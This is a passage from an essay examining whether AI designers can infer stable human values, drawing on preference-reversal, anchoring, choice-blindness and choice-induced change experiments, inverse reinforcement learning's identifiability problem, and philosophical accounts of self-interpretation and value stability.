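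People who said they cared especially about a quality did not give higher scores to answers that had more of it, as measured from the text, but they did give higher scores to answers from models that other participants perceived as having that quality. Whether people seemed to know their own priorities therefore depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. Properties the survey did not ask about, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were associated with the scores at least as strongly as the text measures were.

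Chen and colleagues note that reported and fitted weights can disagree for reasons other than poor self-knowledge. The researcher may have measured the wrong thing, or the person may judge inconsistently, as people do when asked on different days who should get a kidney. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less weight to length in their scores. But knowing about an individual improved predictions of her choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone liked improved them by 1.11. The data included a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate most people's weights well. A designer who wanted a whole utility function would need far more data from each person.

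### The causes of a choice and the value behind it

All these studies test whether people know what caused their choices, but the fixed-goal proposal requires people to know what they value.

A customer who says she wants stockings that last may be right about that but wrong to deny that where the stockings were placed influenced her choice. An AI that copied the causes of her choice would favour whatever was on the right, when it would serve her better by looking for durable stockings.

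People can also know what caused a choice without knowing what they value. A smoker may be sure that a craving made her light a cigarette and still be unsure whether she wants a life without cigarettes. If she reported exactly how much weight the craving has in her decisions, she would score very well in an experiment on self-knowledge, but a designer would still not know whether to build that weight into an AI's goals.

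So a designer can learn less from these experiments than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson did not show that people are ignorant of their values, and accurate reports of how people weigh factors are evidence about their values only if the factors that influence their choices are the ones they value. Someone has to sort the influences on a choice into values and mistakes. Nearly everyone would call the effect of position a mistake. The effect of the job applicant's looks is less clear, since an employer might reject it when asked and still go on hiring attractive people.

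Some values may not show up at all in what a person says or does. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as having several priorities. A given question activates only some of them, and the rest have no effect on the answer. Thousands of choices between flats might reveal nothing about how much a woman values loyalty, and if she seldom thinks about loyalty, she might not mention it either.

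### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Economists have long tried to avoid these problems by ignoring what people say and inferring their preferences from what they choose. Computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. This function represents the person's preferences, as a utility function does in economics.

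The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for them, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They were generous to the observer, who knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer has to split this policy, π, into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into actions, including any biases, bad habits and limits on thinking ahead. A pair fits the evidence if

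p(R) = π

Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs explain this equally well:

| Her planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful AI would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Coffee |
| Takes tea regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

The anti-rational planner, which picks the lower reward, looks silly, but no observation can rule it out. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it does with each reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Then

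(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If one pair of reward and decision rule fits everything a person would ever do, so does the pair with both parts negated. More observation can't show which pair is right. If a woman who chooses tea over coffee also chooses coffee over water, the anti-rational account gives water a higher reward than coffee. Asking her doesn't help either, because talking is also behaviour, and if she preferred coffee and always acted against her preferences, she would tell everyone that she liked tea.

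This is a more general version of the problem with Stigler and Becker's music listener, whose behaviour could reflect either a new skill or a new taste because the observer couldn't measure her skill. Here the observer can't measure the person's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

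The AI's loss could be large. If it serves tea and the woman prefers coffee, she gets −1 instead of 1, the largest possible loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever drink she prefers. It can't guarantee a smaller loss, because favouring either drink increases the expected loss if she prefers the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever an agent does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

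### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference does not rule out the strange pairs, because they are among the simplest available, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's policy has to contain enough information to generate that policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But it is easy to build a pair that is hardly more complex. One way is to use the policy itself as the planner and set every reward to zero, which implies that the person wants nothing. Another way is to give a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Under this pair, she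 is perfectly rational.

A realistic account of a person has to contain more than her policy, because it has to include how far each action falls short of what she wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of how a person turns preferences into actions has to include such distortions in detail. This makes the program that describes her longer, so a rule that favours short programs will select a description in which she never errs or one in which she wants nothing.

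Complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest of all. They therefore restrict the claim to reasonable languages, which nobody has defined precisely. Their claim that every realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is also only a conjecture, backed by examples. The result about the negated pair needs weaker assumptions. Negating both parts takes very little code in any ordinary language, so simplicity can hardly ever distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite.

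### Assumptions that would settle it

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They called these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a sensible action or a likely goal. Any of the following would decide the case of the tea drinker:

- She usually picks the option she likes better.
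- She is telling the truth when she says that she likes tea, and she is in a position to know.
- People who regularly drink something, with nobody forcing them, rarely hate it.

The assumption that she usually picks what she likes better can also be used to estimate how strong her preference is. In a common version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. If she chose tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten, the utility of tea would be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The weights in the experiments with flats come from the same formula, so they also depend on a planner assumed in advance.

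This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the woman always takes the drink on the right, and tea was on the right on those nine mornings, the formula still gives a liking for tea of 2.2. An experimenter could swap the cups and discover that she was responding to position, but not whether position is a bias in her planner or something she values. To call it a bias, the experimenter has to assume that people don't care which side their drinks are on, which is a very safe assumption but doesn't come from her behaviour.

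Other approaches assume more about how people turn preferences into choices. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) considers a shopper who may notice a phone's screen size more than its camera. Suppose an observer can see how often she chooses each phone when only certain attributes are shown. If she follows one of two specified rules for how attention affects choice, these data uniquely determine both her attention and her preferences. Online shops that let customers filter by attribute may already collect such data. But if she follows some other rule, fitting one of these two to her choices could give a precise but mistaken account of what she wants.

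Looking at how a person reaches her decisions may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting as if he has it. She could fold, but she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will win. In this hand, the two goals are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code and see whether it calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half, and whether that estimate comes from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

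Unlike the anti-rational tea drinker, both versions of Alice are believable, and they differ only in their goals and in what they believe about Bob's hand. Reading her code would show which version is correct only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that chance. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so a neuroscientist would have to decide what each part represents before using it as evidence about what the person wants.

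Muehlhauser and Helm cited research suggesting that the brain contains several systems for valuing things. One plans towards goals using a model of the world, while another repeats whatever worked before. They suggested that each person might have a "hidden" utility function inside the planning system, which the other systems prevent from showing consistently in her behaviour. They hoped researchers might then extract it directly and treat the rest as interference. Brain research could show that one system is more consistent than another. But Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to use the planning system because it is the one people would endorse on reflection, and that is a normative assumption. Someone who is loyal to an old friend out of habit might not agree that her habits are interference.

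None of this makes it impossible to learn what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann said their result was no reason for despair, and hoped a few minimal assumptions plus enough data would be enough. I share that hope for easy cases, since nobody seriously believes people always choose what they like least.

The harder cases are those where people disagree about what is rational. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied one such case, choices between gambles in which many people break the independence axiom. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer who treats such choices as errors will infer a different utility function from the same person's behavior than one who treats them as preferences, so part of the AI's goal system would come from the designer.

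### Goetz's moth, lecturer and snakes

Phil Goetz had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by a different route. He imagined interviewing a man called Fred about his preferences, writing a utility function for him, and then finding that Fred consistently failed to maximise it. Either Fred is biased, or Fred as a whole has a preference that his stated beliefs leave out. Goetz thought that there was often no fact about which explanation was correct, and he gave several examples.

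A moth may steer by keeping the moon at a constant angle, though Goetz noted that biologists dispute this. When it circles a lamp, it might believe that the lamp is the moon, or prefer to fly at that angle to bright lights, or just have a motor program that works badly near lamps.

In a story that Goetz called "allegedly true", a psychology lecturer used to pace in front of his class. His students agreed to look interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of the term he gave the whole lecture from the front left corner, and was surprised when they asked him why. He might have had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that would become a bias if he kept standing there the following term.

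Monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than they learn to fear flowers. Suppose people have a similar fear, set off by a snake's shape and movement, that protected their ancestors from venom. If harmless mechanical snakes now filled the world, an AI's designer would have to decide whether people's dislike of them was a value to respect or an outdated way of avoiding venom.

One might answer that a person's likes matter, not the evolutionary purpose behind them. People already reason this way about contraception, since hardly anyone thinks enjoying sex without having children is a mistake. Goetz replied that nobody applies this rule consistently. Applied consistently, the rule would also protect the fear of harmless snakes, the taste for fat, sugar and salt, and the enjoyment of violence.

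He concluded that a value consists of a person's knowledge, her ways of reasoning and her surroundings taken together. A taste for sweet food helped to keep people healthy where such food was scarce and nourishing, but it has different results next to a shop full of sweets. A designer who copies the propositions in a person's head into a new agent with better logic and a different environment can't claim that the agent has her values. Combining evidence from many behaviours would not help, because none of her present behaviour contains information about what she would want with a different mind or in a different world.

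### Which cases survive the replies

A reader called wuwei saw no problem with keeping the taste for fat, sugar and salt as a real preference. The preference is for the taste itself, which is why people enjoy diet drinks almost as much as sugary ones. Accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a bad diet, because people also want to be healthy and that may matter more to them. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a designer can count every liking as a preference and let some outweigh others without calling any of them a mistake, though the designer still needs to know how much weight each one has.

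Goetz asked whether it wasn't odd to build an AI that likes sugar. Michael Vassar replied that the AI shouldn't like sugary tastes itself, but should like people to experience them. This weakens Goetz's conclusion about new agents, which applies to the kind of AI Goetz had in mind, a machine that adopts a person's values and lives by them. An AI that serves people doesn't need to have their tastes, because the people keep their own brains and tastes. But it still has to predict what people will want in circumstances that nobody has met, and Goetz's objection still applies to those predictions.

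The moth is a poor model for people because it can't find out that it is steering by a lamp, so there may be no answer to whether it has a false belief. A person who steered by a lamp because she thought it was the moon would stop when she found out, which would show that her belief was false. A designer can often give people the relevant facts and see what changes.

If the lecturer's students told him what they had done, he would probably say that he wanted them to listen and didn't care where he stood. To accept that answer, a designer has to assume that what a person says once he knows the facts counts for more than his habits. The lecturer would presumably agree, so there may still be a right answer about what he wants, even though his case shows that behaviour alone is ambiguous.

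A woman may know that mechanical snakes are harmless and still hate the sight of them. She has no false belief to correct, so her dislike is harder to explain away. She might want the snakes gone or want to stop minding them, and she may never have had a reason to decide which.

Vassar suggested that an AI could weigh the preferences people would have in the different environments they might create for themselves. Goetz objected that this would require probabilities for things nobody had observed, and that imagining future observations adds no information. He compared it to trying to improve an estimate of where an asteroid is now by simulating its future path and tracing it backwards.

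Goetz's comparison is only partly right. A simulation adds no data, but it can reveal consequences of what one already knows. A good enough model of the woman's brain could predict how she would react to a world full of mechanical snakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already given their observer perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation, and that was not enough to identify the person's values. Even if the AI knew that she would shudder and cross the road, it would have to assume that her reaction reflected either a value or a bias before it could decide what to do about the snakes.

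## How examining a preference can change it

Asking people what they want, or watching what they choose, works best if they already have a preference and the procedure doesn't change it. Many psychologists think that often neither condition holds. They study constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question or making a choice rather than retrieving them from memory.

The idea that introspection partly creates what it reports can mean three things. The method of asking might affect the answer, so that a person prefers one option when she chooses between two but puts a higher price on the other. Answering might change her preference afterwards. Or her interpretation of what she cares about might be part of what she cares about, so that a new interpretation would give her a new value. Psychologists have tested the first two possibilities. The third comes from philosophy,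 and experiments provide only indirect evidence about it.

### Choosing bets and pricing them

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

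On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from one utility function, the bet a person chose should also have had the higher price.

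People who chose the long shot nearly always priced it higher too, but people who chose the safe bet usually put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Across six pairs, the answers divided like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
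| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Carelessness can't explain this pattern. Suppose that people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and that they sometimes slip at random when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The figures in the table put p(1 − p) at about 0.29, but it can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p. So no single set of true preferences plus random slips would produce these answers.

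Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point, so other features matter more. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. People chose the safe bet more often when the long shot's possible loss was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but the relative size of the losses made no difference to the prices. They priced the long shot higher more often when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (0.55), but this made no difference to their choices (−0.03).

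In a third experiment, 14 men playing for real money made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still showed the reversal at least sometimes. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one man chose a safe bet, a near-certain 400 points, over a long shot, an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, all three times. But he priced the safe bet at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The trader would then have both bets again and 150 of his points. Traders could exploit Omohundro's driver in the same way.

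The researchers interviewed 11 of the men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could exploit them. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt. The nine who changed an answer may have found a preference they already had, or they may have picked one to end an awkward conversation.

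Someone who believes in a fixed core can say that the students' choices were right and their prices were miscalculated. Their imaginary selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected value. That explanation is reasonable for gambles, because most people want money for what it buys and can be shown that they have miscalculated. But nobody can do the same calculation for friendship or privacy. If people rank those two differently in a survey that asks for ratings than in one that asks for choices, a designer has to decide which survey to believe.

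### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. One of their answers could count as a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

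Psychologists call such a number an anchor. Ariely and colleagues also tested anchors on an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some students considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. Those with the low anchor asked for 40 cents on average, and those with the high anchor asked for 60. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of listening and pricing.

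Yet within each group the answers were orderly. Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, in about the same proportions. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security number. Ariely and colleagues suggested that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one for some arbitrary reason, and then stay consistent with it. For example, a woman who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will pay at least $25 for a better one.

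This matters for the fixed-core view because consistent choices look like evidence of an underlying preference. An economist who watched the woman buy wine for a year might find no contradictions and fit a utility function to her purchases. The function would predict her behaviour well, but it would partly reflect the first number anyone mentioned to her.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported failing to replicate the noise result, but Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the team's data were entirely consistent with the original result.

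In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof report a larger, preregistered test with 316 people. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower rolls €5.79, a difference chance could easily explain. When Ioannidis and colleagues pooled their result with earlier experiments that used real payments, they found that anchors had an effect if participants might have taken the number as a hint, especially for unfamiliar goods, but not if participants could plainly see that it was random. In one earlier study, about a third of participants said they had thought their own social security number was informative.

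*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results covering prices and judgements of all kinds, fits this fairly well. The average gap between the answers of people given high and low anchors was large, at 0.83 standard deviations, but random numbers had a smaller effect or none.

So anchors may often change people's beliefs about what a thing is worth without changing how much they like it. Hardly anyone knows what a cordless keyboard ought to cost. In a version of the noise experiment with 90 students, the anchor changed the price they demanded but not where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test.

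This is only partly good news for someone who hopes to find stable preferences. The price at which a woman would give up an hour of quiet also reflects a preference, between quiet and money, and an AI working for her would make trades like that all the time. If she has no settled rate of exchange, the AI can know everything she likes and still not know how much of one thing to give up for another.

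### Explaining a preference

Ariely and colleagues found that the first anchor had more influence than later ones, at least within a single session. Other psychologists have looked for longer-lasting effects, and some began by studying introspection.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Some wrote down why they felt as they did about each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for the students who didn't write down reasons. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and those who analysed their reasons or assessed every attribute of every course agreed less with expert opinion than those who did neither.

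Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged a similar worry, that people's attitudes might be better informed after they had thought about their reasons. To test this, they let students choose a poster to take home. Of those who had first explained what they liked and disliked about the posters, 36% chose a humorous one over a print of a painting, compared with 5% of the others. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others were.

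Wilson and colleagues thought that people mention whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a Monet is beautiful, so the student talks herself into liking the joke. Later her original feeling returns. If that is right, the change is real but temporary, and it is a reason to doubt introspection more than the fixed core, since she must have an earlier preference to return to. The evidence that the feeling returns is weak, though, because the jam and poster studies were both small and people may simply tire of a joke sooner than a painting.

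A designer who wants people to explain their values before an AI adopts them therefore can't be sure whether an explanation is the most careful answer a person ever gives or a list of the things she found easiest to say.

### Defending an answer nobody gave

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice. Their first example was the men who explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. In a study reported in 2014, they showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants had noticed no more than a third of the switches. In the second round, they chose the faces they had originally rejected more often than they otherwise would have, and they later rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them individually.

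People may not care much which of two strangers is better looking, so Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and others (2018) tried the same thing with political opinions. Participants marked how far they agreed with statements about current issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of the marks to the opposite side. Participants then confirmed their answers, and some also had to give arguments for them. In the first experiment, with 140 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they gave their opinions again a week later, their views had shifted towards the altered answers, and considerably further among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

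The arguments participants give seem to cause much of the change. A participant who only sees a false mark might later repeat it because she vaguely remembers it. But someone who has explained why the government should, say, take in more refugees has heard herself argue for it, and she trusts herself. People skilled in analytical thinking corrected more of the false answers. Political involvement made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to help.

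Careful introspection can also help people notice when their choice has been switched. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer first helped some participants recall step by step how they had made their choice. These participants detected about 80% of the switches, compared with about a third among the rest. They were describing an experience rather than defending an opinion, so a designer might do better to ask people what happened when they chose than why they made the choice.

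### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Even when nobody interferes, making a choice may change a preference. In a 1956 study by the psychologist Jack Brehm, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and rated them all again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists used this method for half a century and usually got the same result. Many explained it by saying that people want to feel they have chosen well.

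In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out that, because ratings are imperfect measures, the method would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a hundred women rate a toaster and a lamp at 5 each. Half of them really like the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other half the reverse, but their first ratings were each off by a point. All of them choose the appliance they really prefer. When they rate the appliances again, more accurately on average, the chosen one gets about 6 and the rejected one about 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 without any change in liking, because the choice revealed information that the first ratings had missed.

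Chen and Risen tested this by moving the choice to the end, after participants had rated everything twice. The choice couldn't have affected those ratings, but they still moved apart in the direction of the choice, so at least part of the classic effect must have come from the method.

Later studies used the reversed order as a control. If the gap grows by 2 points when people choose last and by 2.5 when they choose between the two ratings, then choosing accounts for the extra half point. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem in another way. They told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names would flash up too briefly to read. In fact only meaningless symbols appeared, so the choice couldn't reveal any preference between the destinations. Afterwards, participants gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had chosen, but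 not when a computer had made the choice.

In 2021, Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies, with about 2,200 participants, that avoided Chen and Risen's problem. They found that choosing did change preferences, by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists count as small to medium. The change may also last, since Sharot's group had still detected a difference two and a half to three years after an ordinary set of holiday choices.

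In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a test of a related idea, run in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 students who wrote short essays. Some argued for a university policy they opposed. Cognitive dissonance theory predicted that they would come to favour it more if they felt free to refuse, but feeling free made no significant difference. Students who argued for the unwelcome policy did end up more favourable to it than students who wrote about something neutral. Arguments also accounted for most of the change in Strandberg's experiments, so there is better evidence that producing reasons changes attitudes than that the need to justify a free choice does.

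The studies of free choice are limited because people usually choose between options they rated about equally, since an easier choice wouldn't reveal much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for AI systems that starts from the fact that preferences change, conclude from this literature that choices change preferences mostly when the preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. They also describe eliciting preferences as an intervention in how they form. This is a fair description of a woman torn between two holidays, but it applies less obviously to her wish to see her children.

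### Interpretation as part of the value

The results of these experiments are all possible even if a preference doesn't depend on what the person thinks it is. A question could change a preference the way a thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, which has a definite temperature before and after. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a stronger claim in his essay "Self-Interpreting Animals", published in a 1985 collection.

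Taylor began with emotions such as shame. To feel ashamed, a person has to see something about herself as shameful, and we can't explain what that means without mentioning what matters to her as a person, such as her dignity. She can learn what she cares about from feelings like this. But they also depend on how she understands her situation, and she understands it in words. If she accepts a different description of the situation, she will feel something different. Taylor concluded that the interpretation is part of the feeling.

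Suppose a student is ashamed of her parents' accent, then comes to think that she has absorbed a snobbery she despises. She may stop being ashamed of her parents and become ashamed of having been ashamed. Her loyalty to them doesn't seem to have been there fully formed all along, but she doesn't seem to have made it up either, since she could have tried to describe herself as a snob with no regrets and found that the description didn't fit.

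Taylor thought that people can misunderstand themselves, and that a shallow or self-deceiving interpretation produces distorted feelings. There must therefore be something that people are trying to get right when they interpret themselves, even if it is less definite before they put it into words.

A critic can accept the example and still deny that interpretation is part of the value. The student's new thought may merely have caused a new feeling, as a cup of coffee might have. No questionnaire could tell the two accounts apart, because both predict the same answers before and after. They differ over what a perfect brain scan could have found before she began to think. If the critic is right, the scan could in principle have recorded exactly what she valued. If Taylor is right, it would have found an unfinished state that she could have articulated in more than one way, so her value would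 not yet have been definite enough to copy.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

The American philosopher Richard Moran reached a related conclusion in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) by asking how people know their own minds. He built on an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks a woman whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about armies and governments rather than looking inward. Her answer to the question about the world is also her answer to the question about her belief. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had compared introspection to one part of the brain scanning another. Moran thought this view, on which introspection detects a state that is already there, left out something important.

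According to Moran, she can do this because what she believes is up to her, in the sense that it depends on what she takes to be good reasons. When she answers, she is making up her mind. She could instead study herself as a psychologist would. For example, a patient may accept her analyst's excellent evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her. If she considers the facts and can't see any betrayal, she can report the belief but can't sincerely say "he betrayed me". Moran thought something has gone wrong when people can know their attitudes only in this way.

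He applied the account to desires too, but only to those that depend on reasons. Hunger is not one of them, since people don't become hungry by concluding that they should eat. But a woman who wonders whether she wants to leave her job mostly thinks about the job, and by the time she has an answer she may have decided to leave.

Nishi Shah and David Velleman (2005) identified a problem with using this as a method of self-knowledge. "Do I believe this?" can mean "Do I believe it already?" or "Shall I believe it?" Thinking about the evidence is a good way to decide whether to believe something, but it can produce a new belief and so keep a person from finding out what she believed before. Shah and Velleman suggested that a person who wants to know what she already believes should ask herself the question and notice what answer comes to mind before she starts to reason. She can ask about her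 desires in the same way. Wilson's jam tasters who rated the jams without giving reasons were roughly in this position, since they had less opportunity to change their minds.

So people can sometimes detect what they already want, and Moran's view allows for this. But he gives a reason to doubt that an AI should always act on what they detect. A man asked about foreigners might first think of them with suspicion, then reject the thought as soon as he considers it. The first thought may accurately reflect his existing attitude, but it isn't obvious that he would want an AI to act on it.

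Moran's account also allows for stable values. A person who makes up her mind on the same grounds every time will give the same answer for forty years, but that answer is a decision rather than a fixed fact about her. Moran discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and then sees the gaming table. He can't rely on yesterday's resolution as he could on a locked door, because it holds only if he still stands by it. An AI that adopted a woman's stated values as a permanent goal would be treating her decision as binding even if she no longer stood by it. She might welcome that, as a gambler might welcome a ban from the casino, but it would be a further decision, which the AI couldn't infer from the first.

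### How deep the effects go

Most of the measured effects concern things that people don't care about much or haven't thought about before. Anchors have more effect on the price people set for listening to an unpleasant noise than on the price they set for a bottle of wine. In 1989, Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that explaining an attitude tended to change it when people knew little about the subject, but not when they knew a lot. When two options are nearly tied, a person who picks the wrong one loses almost nothing by her own standards, so an AI that made the same mistake would do little harm.

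A few studies have tested opinions closer to what people would call their values. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to fill in a questionnaire on moral principles or current moral issues. When they turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away, leaving two of their answers beside statements with the opposite meaning. When they reread the page aloud and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of an opinion they had just given. The experiment did not test whether they still thought so the next day, but it suggests that people can fail to recognise a moral opinion they marked on a scale a few minutes earlier.

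Gregory Maio and James Olson published the most direct test in 1998. They proposed that people treat values such as helpfulness as truisms, which everybody accepts and hardly anybody has had to defend. If so, explaining why one holds such a value should change it, as explaining a taste for jam does. Students who analysed their reasons for holding these values changed how important they rated them. In a further experiment, this change did not occur when students had first been given reasons supporting the values.

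This counts against the idea that values are firmer than preferences because they are more fundamental. A value can be important to someone who has never examined it, and that lack of examination seems to make it easy to change. But a changed rating is far from a changed commitment. A woman who decides on reflection that helpfulness is slightly less important than she thought will probably still help her neighbour with the shopping. Her earlier rating wasn't necessarily the true one either, since she gave it without thinking.

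The same evidence is more troubling for questions that people have never had to face. A powerful AI would need to know, for example, whether people want to live for a thousand years or share the world with minds unlike their own. Few people have a settled view on such questions. They are like a student asked to put a price on a strange noise she has just heard. If people are asked carefully, they may give a thoughtful answer and even keep to it for the rest of their lives, but a designer who recorded that answer would have helped to produce it.

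## How much human values change over time

A designer can ask a person the same question again next week or in ten years, and eventually ask her children. If she has a stable core of values and the question measures it, her answers should agree. If her children's answers also agree with hers, they may share that core. Researchers have repeated questions over days, years and generations. Some conclude that values are stable and others that they change, partly because "stable" can mean several things.

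### Order, average and noise

Rank-order stability is how much people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation between two surveys, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place and close to 0 if the earlier survey doesn't help predict the later one. Average change is the change in the group's mean. Measurement noise is the part of an answer that comes from inattention, a passing mood or a misread question.

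Suppose four women rate the importance of security out of 100, and a year later they rate it again. Here are their original ratings and three possible results of the later survey:

| | Ann | Beth | Carol | Dee | Average | Rank correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Everyone gains 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 1 |
| Neighbours swap places | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0.6 |
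| Everyone slips by 5 | 25 | 35 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 1 |

If everyone gains 10 points, the average rises but the order doesn't change. If neighbours swap places, each woman moves by 20 points and the average stays the same. If everyone slips by 5 points when marking the scale, noise increases but the average and the order don't change.

In practice, a researcher who has only the survey numbers can't rule out that the swaps are noise or that the slips are four small but real changes in values. A third survey would help tell them apart, because lasting changes would still show up and most of the noise would not.

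Noise also makes people's values look less stable than they are. If nobody's values change, but noise accounts for 30% of the variation in each survey, the correlation between two surveys will be about 0.7.

### The same choice a few days later

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, and how many years of life they would gain. The analysis covered 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of 60 choices, on average about two days apart. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients shuffled so that people would be less likely to remember them.

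On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when four favoured each.

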